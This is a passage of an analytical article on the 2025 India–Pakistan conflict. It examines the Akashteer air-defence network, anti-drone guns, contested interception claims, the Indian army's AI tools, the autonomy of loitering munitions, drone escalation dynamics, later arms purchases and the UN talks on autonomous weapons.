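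The evidence that Akashteer uses AI is thinner. The Hitavada's *BEL's Akashteer proves its mettle* (2025) calls the system "AI-driven", and Defstrat mentions "AI-based fusion algorithms". But the official name includes the word "automated", and the Press Information Bureau's text never mentions AI. That text boasts that Akashteer strikes faster than anything else in the world, so the Bureau had good reason to advertise AI if it could.

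Engineers can merge radar tracks with ordinary statistics, without machine learning. Vohra says that the IACCS was working across the air force by 2010, and that it was the model for Akashteer and Bharat Electronics helped develop both. A learned model could help with a harder task, such as telling a drone from a bird, and Akashteer may contain one, but nobody has published a technical description that shows it.

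### Old guns and quiet radars

India put its anti-aircraft guns, jammers and half a dozen anti-drone lasers at the front and kept its missile batteries farther back, according to Balachandran's digest. Fontanellaz found that guns destroyed more than half of the Pakistani drones over the four days. Jamming and spoofing, which feeds a drone false navigation signals, also played a major role.

Many of the guns were decades old. Peri writes that the army had long been waiting to replace its L-70 and Zu-23 guns, but that slow procurement kept them in service until cheap drones gave them a new purpose. The army had fitted them with better sights and motors, and with ammunition that bursts in the air and can destroy a drone without a direct hit.

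According to Vohra, the L-70 fires 240 to 300 rounds a minute to an effective range of 4 km, and its upgrade added a radar, day-and-night sights and automatic tracking. The Schilka, which carries four 23 mm guns, now works with a radar that can track targets 20 km away. India's D4 counter-drone system, which its defence research agency developed, has a 3 km engagement zone. Each of these weapons protects only a small area, so India needed many of them. Layton reports some 1,000 guns and 750 short-range missiles.

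The L-70's automatic tracking is probably the most direct form of automation here, since it keeps the gun pointed at a moving drone. Akashteer's contribution was less visible. Fontanellaz says the combined army and air force picture drew on optical sensors, the few radars India kept running and many reports from civilians. Commanders could therefore leave most missile radars off and switch each one on briefly, when a target was already well within range. Batteries also moved whenever they risked detection, and in his account Pakistan never managed to map them.

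This explanation is plausible because it deals with the problem the decoys were meant to create. It would also mean that Pakistan lost hundreds of drones without getting the information it wanted. But Pakistan's air force claims that on the last night one of its JF-17 fighters hit two radars of the S-400 battery at Adampur with CM-400AKG missiles. India denies this, and Fontanellaz records no significant damage to the battery. If the claim were true, Pakistan would have found at least one of the batteries it was looking for.

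### "Every inbound projectile"

The Press Information Bureau claims that Akashteer "intercepted and neutralised every inbound projectile" on the night of 9–10 May, but India's military had already contradicted this. At the foreign ministry's briefing on the morning of 10 May, Wing Commander Vyomika Singh said that Indian forces had neutralised the "majority of the vectors". She acknowledged limited damage to equipment and personnel at the air force stations at Udhampur, Pathankot, Adampur and Bhuj. Colonel Sofiya Qureshi's Hindi statement at the same briefing also named Bathinda.

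That evening the defence ministry said Pakistan's claims to have destroyed airfields at Pathankot, Bhuj and elsewhere were false, according to the Embassy of India, Rabat's *Transcript of Special briefing by MOD on OPERATION SINDOOR* (2025). The denial is consistent with the morning's admission, since a base can suffer some damage and keep working, but it does not support the claim that nothing got through.

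Akashteer's defenders could argue that the damage doesn't count against it, because it is an army network and the damage was at air force stations, which the IACCS protects. According to Defstrat, the army credited Akashteer with a "near 100%" record in the sectors where it was deployed, a narrower claim that outsiders cannot check without a list of those sectors. The same article gives India as a whole a 100 per cent success rate, which the briefing rules out. The briefing did not give the cause of the damage at each base, so either drones or missiles could have been responsible.

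A perfect record would have been extraordinary. Shashidhar cites a night in September 2026 when Ukraine, after more than four years of practice, stopped 186 of 212 Russian drones, or 88 per cent. At that rate, about 74 of the 600 drones in Fontanellaz's account would have got through on 8–9 May. The comparison is loose because Pakistan's drones were mostly smaller and many were decoys. The Indian military said only that it had brought down "a number" of the drones on 8–9 May. Naik and Fontanellaz's anniversary paper, *When Strategy Met Geopolitics* (2026), says that India countered "most" of Pakistan's attacks. That is a strong result for a defence facing several hundred aircraft along such a long border, and it fits the admitted damage.

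### Indian air defence in late 2026

India has since bought or approved much more equipment to counter drones. In July 2026 its Defence Acquisition Council approved Akash Tarang, an anti-drone electronic-warfare system, as part of a 520-billion-rupee package, according to The Week's *'Akash Tarang' EW system, anti-tank guided missiles & more* (2026). In October the defence ministry signed a contract with Bharat Electronics for an improved version of the low-level radar that feeds Akashteer. The new version can track "mini and micro drones" and rank targets by priority, according to The Hitavada's *Govt inks Rs 770 cr deal for low radars* (2026).

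The army is also looking for ways to bring down drones without using up ammunition and missiles. In February it asked companies for information on up to 45 drone interception systems and 50 drone catchers, according to IANS's *Foreign anti-drone technology enters India as armed forces seek kinetic interceptors* (2026). Such a request comes well before a purchase.

Shashidhar criticises India for buying devices faster than it has decided who commands them and how they share information. Akashteer is meant to solve part of this problem, and in 2025 Vohra expected the army to have the full system by early 2027. India has also discussed selling it to the United Arab Emirates, according to The Week's *What makes India's Akashteer defence system an attractive option for the UAE?* (2026). The larger plan, Mission Sudarshan Chakra, would join the S-400, Akash and newer Indian missiles in one national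 network by 2035, according to Jagran's *S-400, कुशा और आकाश* (2026).

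## What the conflict showed about AI, autonomy and escalation

Five months after the fighting, the army gave India's most detailed account of AI in Operation Sindoor. The account mostly concerned software for staff officers. On 6 October 2025 Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who headed the army's information systems directorate during the conflict, briefed reporters in New Delhi. ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India’s first AI-enabled operation* reports his claim that India had never before used AI so heavily in a cross-border operation.

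### The army's AI tools and the 94 per cent figure

The army used 23 applications to build a shared picture of operations, intelligence and logistics. According to Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025), AI merged data from many sensors, and small language models, which are smaller versions of the models behind chatbots, helped analyse it. Officers used AI to review the previous three hours of fighting and heat maps to help decide where to send resources.

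Another tool, which the army built with the India Meteorological Department, forecast the weather. Wind pushes long-range artillery shells off course, so gunners need to know the wind along a shell's whole path, including the part over Pakistan. ThePrint says the tool forecast 48 hours ahead, while Rediff, reporting the same briefing, says 72.

Sahni's boldest claim was that a model let the army pinpoint where a gun or missile unit would be, with 94 per cent accuracy. He said the model was trained on 26 years of data on Pakistani forces, including the frequencies of their sensors and the units that operated them, and was combined with live data. The figure describes how accurately equipment locations were predicted, though ThePrint's subheading, "pinpoint targeting with 94% accuracy", makes it sound like the share of shots that hit. Rediff quotes him as claiming "over 90 per cent accuracy"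 for tracking sensors, which may or may not be the same result.

Neither article explains how the army calculated the figure. If Pakistan had 100 guns along a stretch of border and 94 of them had not moved for a month, an officer with last month's map would also be right 94 times. If the model marked 500 possible positions and 94 of the guns were at marked positions, it would have found 94 per cent of the guns, but more than 400 of its marks would be on empty ground. To judge the claim, outsiders would need to know how many predictions the army tested, how close a prediction had to be to count as correct, how often the equipment moved and how anyone confirmed its true position.

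There is also some evidence that the shared picture worked less smoothly than Sahni suggested. *Deep Learning From Operation Sindoor* (Lalwani, Arya and Brostoff, 2026) says that unconnected networks and "slow manual data fusion" may have delayed Indian decisions. It quotes an Indian colonel complaining of persistent data delays that hindered "unified targeting". Both accounts could be right if the software worked well at headquarters but units in the field were slow to send and receive data. But the paper lists AI-enabled data fusion among the capabilities India resolved to build after the war, while Sahni says the army already had it.

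Sahni also promised a larger, military-specific language model, which played no part in the conflict. He said it would be fully functional, after testing, in about six months, or around April 2026.

He said that humans stayed in the loop throughout. If so, the army's AI tools only supported human decisions. The Harpy, the most likely autonomous weapon of the conflict, does not need AI.

### Has autonomous warfare reached South Asia?

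Some commentators run AI and autonomy together. An article in South Asian Voices, an online policy magazine, says that India and Pakistan struck cities and military installations using "artificial intelligence (AI) targeting", but it does not say which strikes or which software. The broader argument that autonomous warfare has arrived in the region rests on three premises:

1. The main weapons were autonomous.
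2. Those weapons decided the outcome.
3. The next conflict will follow the same pattern.

The claim that the main weapons were autonomous holds only for the Harpy, which was used in unknown numbers. Madhavan calls it a "fire and forget" weapon in *Loitering munitions*. The Harop normally has an operator who chooses the target, and Akashteer directs weapons but is not one itself. D. S. Hooda, a retired lieutenant general who once led India's northern army command, writes in The Tribune's *The real drone war is yet to come* that most of Pakistan's drones were unarmed. Unarmed drones are not autonomous weapons, even if they fly themselves.

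Autonomous weapons supported India's strikes but did not decide the outcome. India did its heaviest damage on 10 May with BrahMos and SCALP cruise missiles and other long-range weapons, aimed at air bases whose positions it already knew. Decoys and Harops went in first and may have helped by damaging radars or persuading crews to switch them off. However, India's missiles had got through on 7 May without that help, which suggests they did not depend on it. The ceasefire also owed a good deal to American diplomacy.

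Hooda thinks the four-day conflict is a poor blueprint for the next one, as both countries are still at an early stage of drone warfare. He accepts that so short a conflict is a poor comparison with Ukraine, but cites estimates that Russia and Ukraine have between one and two million drones in their inventories, while Pakistan sent hundreds a night and India sent fewer. He argues that drones are so important in Ukraine because they are cheap and used in large numbers, and a small infantry unit there can have its own $500 aircraft. A Harop costs about $700,000, as much as 1,400 of those aircraft.

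Jamming is the best reason to expect more autonomy. Lalwani and colleagues say that many Indian drones used open radio frequencies that were vulnerable to interference, and that India had never faced jamming and spoofing on such a scale. If jamming cuts the link between an operator and a munition, the munition can abort, crash or finish the attack on its own. A military that loses many drones this way has an incentive to let them finish the attack. Madhavan also expects loitering munitions to gain autonomy as they become more sophisticated, but she worries that software will not understand the purpose behind a commander's order. A munition could correctly identify a radar and attack it an hour after the government had decided to stop attacking radars.

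So the argument is more convincing as a forecast than as a description of May 2025.

### Do drones lower the threshold for using force?

The argument that drones make escalation more likely rests on three claims: governments use them sooner than other weapons, each side interprets them differently, and they leave less time for decisions. None of these claims depends on the drones being autonomous.

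Humayun (2026) argues in *South Asia's Escalation Problem in 2026* that drones let a government attack in situations where it would otherwise hold back, because no pilot is at risk.

India's record before 2025 counts against this. It bought Harpys in the late 1990s and Harops in 2009 (Rana, 2026, *How the Indian Air Force is preparing for drone warfare*), yet it responded to militant attacks with a ground raid in 2016 and with crewed aircraft in 2019. In 2025 it used cruise missiles on the first night, though drones were the milder option. By General Chauhan's account, the defence minister had wanted more than the drone and artillery strike first planned.

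The claim fits the following two nights better. Clary's Stimson Center paper suggests that the fighting could have ended on 7 May, after India had punished militant groups and Pakistan had shot down Indian jets. Pakistan's leaders apparently decided this was not enough. Drones let them hit back without risking pilots, and loitering munitions let India reply while its crewed aircraft were reportedly grounded.

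Whether that was dangerous depends on what the two governments would have done without drones. Drones prolonged the conflict if the governments would otherwise have stopped, but delayed something worse if they would otherwise have fired missiles on 8 May. Humayun acknowledges that optimists might see drones as "shock absorbers" because they add steps between artillery and missiles.

One Indian statement suggests that the drones did little to limit escalation. Air Marshal Bharti said on 11 May that after "relentless attacks" by Pakistani drones, India's leaders decided it was time for a "strike where it would hurt". On his account, the drone raids led directly to India's missile strikes on air bases. But India had a political interest in presenting those strikes as a reply, and Pakistan was also firing ballistic missiles that night.

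### How Pakistan saw the strikes of 8 May

Joshua White, a former US official, describes an informal "grammar" of escalation in Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war*. Both armies are used to artillery fire across the Line of Control and do not find it especially alarming. Ballistic missiles are at the other extreme, because they are fast and destructive and could foreshadow nuclear use. Drones and loitering munitions fall in a "murky middle ground", where the two sides may disagree about how serious an attack is.

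The best example is 8 May, when India presented its morning attacks on radars as a proportionate reply to Pakistan's overnight drone raids. But Pakistan had denied the raids, so to its own public the Indian strikes looked like fresh aggression. Its military spokesman said India had "lost the plot". According to Clary, some members of the Pakistani elite complained privately that their government should have hit back the night before.

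Even a Pakistani who believed India's account might have thought the reply disproportionate. Pakistan's drones had gone mainly towards smaller cities, while India's went to Karachi and Lahore, Pakistan's two largest cities. India's choice of radars as targets was also provocative. White notes that attacks on air defences can look like preparation for a deeper assault, and India carried one out two days later.

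Drones contributed to the misunderstanding by making it easier for Pakistan to deny its attacks. A shot-down jet leaves a pilot or a body, and ballistic missiles leave larger wreckage and usually more damage. Pakistan kept up its denial for two nights of drone raids and dropped it once it had escalated to heavier weapons. There is still a good case that the denial was the main cause, because Pakistan's commanders knew what they had launched and so could at least see that India was replying to something.

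The denial probably also made it harder for Pakistan to stop, because the government could not tell its public that it had already retaliated. On 9 May the military spokesman rejected calls for de-escalation, saying that India "should take a hit" for the damage it had done and that Pakistan had so far only been protecting itself. Pakistan did acknowledge its missile and drone attacks on the last night, so it could then claim to have answered India. Clary thinks this may have helped it accept a ceasefire.

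The drones themselves do not seem to have greatly alarmed either military. White takes this as a sign that drones may carry a relatively low risk of escalation, but warns that a future strike disabling a critical radar could provoke a disproportionate response.

### Did drones leave less time to decide?

Madhavan points out that once the operator of a Harop loitering munition has found a target, someone must decide quickly whether to attack, before air defences shoot the munition down. This time pressure does not mean that a prime minister has less time to decide whether to continue a war.

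A South Asian Voices article argues that AI could cause this larger problem. In its scenario, software connects sensors, electronic warfare and weapons so closely that a false missile alert triggers retaliation before political leaders understand what has happened. This would require giving the software authority to launch an attack, which neither country is publicly known to have done. The article gives no example from May 2025 of a false alert that set off a strike. In a weaker but more plausible version, leaders keep the final decision but rely on a computer-generated picture that they have no time to check.

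The drone exchanges left hours for deliberation between rounds, so they do not support Ladwig's further claim that the pace of India's operations "compressed decision cycles to minutes". Pakistan attacked overnight, India replied in the morning, and another round followed the next night. Drones are also slow. A Harop takes nearly half an hour to cover a distance that a supersonic missile covers in less than ten minutes.

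Decision time shrank most on the last night, when both sides were firing missiles. India reported high-speed missile attacks from 1:40 a.m. Indian time and hit Nur Khan at about 3:00 a.m. Clary writes that neither side could have been sure "whose turn it was". CISS, a Pakistani think tank, also warns about decision time, mostly in relation to missiles. It adds that the BrahMos can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so a defender who sees one coming may not know which it is. A defender would not mistake an incoming Harop for a nuclear attack.

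### Was the fighting ever out of control?

Ladwig calls India's approach "bounded punishment", a series of precise strikes that inflict military losses but are deliberately limited in targets, duration and scope. India avoided civilian targets and, he says, nuclear sites, and Pakistan did not retaliate against India's strategic forces. Clary also thinks both governments calibrated their actions, although each sometimes saw the other's response as an escalation. The conflict's short duration and relatively low death toll support both accounts.

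Ladwig calls drones a "central escalatory dynamic" because they blur the distinction between reconnaissance, harassment and attack. He thinks political control kept the conflict limited despite this.

Others give the two governments less credit for managing escalation. White advises scepticism towards later claims that the conflict was carefully managed, since much of the fighting looked improvised. CISS says the conflict should be read as a warning, not as proof that limited war between nuclear powers is safe. Lalwani and colleagues note that India's control of escalation was not obvious to the United States, which pressed for a ceasefire.

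US Vice President J. D. Vance called Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, at about 9:30 p.m. Indian time on 9 May, before the heaviest strikes. He called because of intelligence that officials described to CNN as alarming, though its content is not public. The next morning Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons, but three hours later the defence minister said that no meeting was scheduled. Clary still judges that there was less open nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises.

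Six months after Ladwig published, Chauhan said that a stray Indian munition must have come down in the Kirana Hills, where he said Pakistan has nuclear facilities. If he is right, India chose its targets carefully but did not control where all of its weapons landed, which is harder to fit with Ladwig's account. The fighting stopped anyway, but Pakistan might have responded differently if the munition had damaged something important. Ladwig does say that accidental escalation cannot be ruled out, and the stray munition is the most concrete example so far of how a drone could cause it.

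### What both militaries have bought and planned since

The largest reported purchase is Pakistan's. In May 2026 the Turkish company Pasifik Teknoloji announced on KAP, Turkey's corporate disclosure platform, a framework agreement to supply 100,000 Merküt drones to an unnamed "friendly and allied country". In November, the Telugu-language newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026) named Pakistan as the buyer. The agreement does not confirm delivery, but 100,000 drones would be more than 160 times the highest estimate for the night of 8–9 May, which was about 600.

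The Merküt, though, is a different kind of drone, a first-person-view model that a pilot normally steers into the target by video. Such drones usually have a short range, so they would matter most near the Line of Control, where much of the killing took place in 2025. The same agreement includes 500 ground units that the company calls autonomous but describes as serving in support and observation roles.

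People sometimes confuse this agreement with a smaller one from September 2026, in which Pakistan placed a "limited procurement order" with Powerus, an American drone company backed by two of Donald Trump's sons. The parties did not disclose the number of drones, and an accompanying memorandum did not oblige Pakistan to buy more. Less than three months earlier, Powerus had given an Indian manufacturer exclusive rights to make and sell its drone interceptors in India, according to *Pakistan’s new drone deal is with Trump-backed firm also selling to India* (2026), an Al Jazeera report republished by the Dominican Republic Post.

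Pakistan is also building up its own production. ProPakistani's *Turkey Reportedly Finalizes Plan to Set Up Drone Production Facility in Pakistan* (2025) relays a Bloomberg report of a planned factory that would assemble Turkish long-range and stealth-capable drones. According to Quwa's *The Pakistan Air Force Will Seek a New Long-Range Air-to-Air Missile*, the army wants cheap strike drones that can fly 2,000 to 3,000 km. For defence, Pakistan's air force showed a Chinese short-range missile system, a Turkish anti-aircraft gun and a Turkish counter-drone weapon in a September 2026 video, Janes reports. Pakistan set up an Army Rocket Force Command in August 2025 to bring its conventional missiles under one headquarters, and tested a 750 km-range cruise missile in May 2026.

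India's air force published a roadmap for uncrewed aircraft in September 2026, at a three-day trial of Indian-made drones and counter-drone systems in the Rajasthan desert. Rana reports that the roadmap covers engines, sensors, communication links, electronic warfare and autonomy, areas where India has long depended on imports. The air force also demonstrated Vayu UTtaM, a system for tracking drones in crowded airspace. The air force has 29 fighter squadrons out of an authorised 42.5, and it fears having to use missiles worth tens of millions of rupees against drones that cost a few hundred thousand.

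India is also spending on surveillance and missiles. Lalwani and colleagues list 52 military satellites costing $3.2 billion, six airborne radar aircraft, and cheaper guided rockets to supplement the BrahMos, which costs about $5 million per missile. CISS says India also plans to extend the BrahMos's range to around 800 km. If the main danger is having too little time to decide, the new missiles on both sides are a bigger concern than the drones.

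### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

According to South Asian Voices, Pakistan has repeatedly called at the UN for "meaningful human control" over military AI, while India supports openness, safety, trust and accountability in AI. Pakistan's position directly addresses who controls an attack. India's principles could allow a weapon like the Harpy if a commander remained accountable for launching it. Neither state is close to facing a binding rule. States meeting in Geneva in November 2026 agreed only to keep working by consensus, which lets any participating state block a text.
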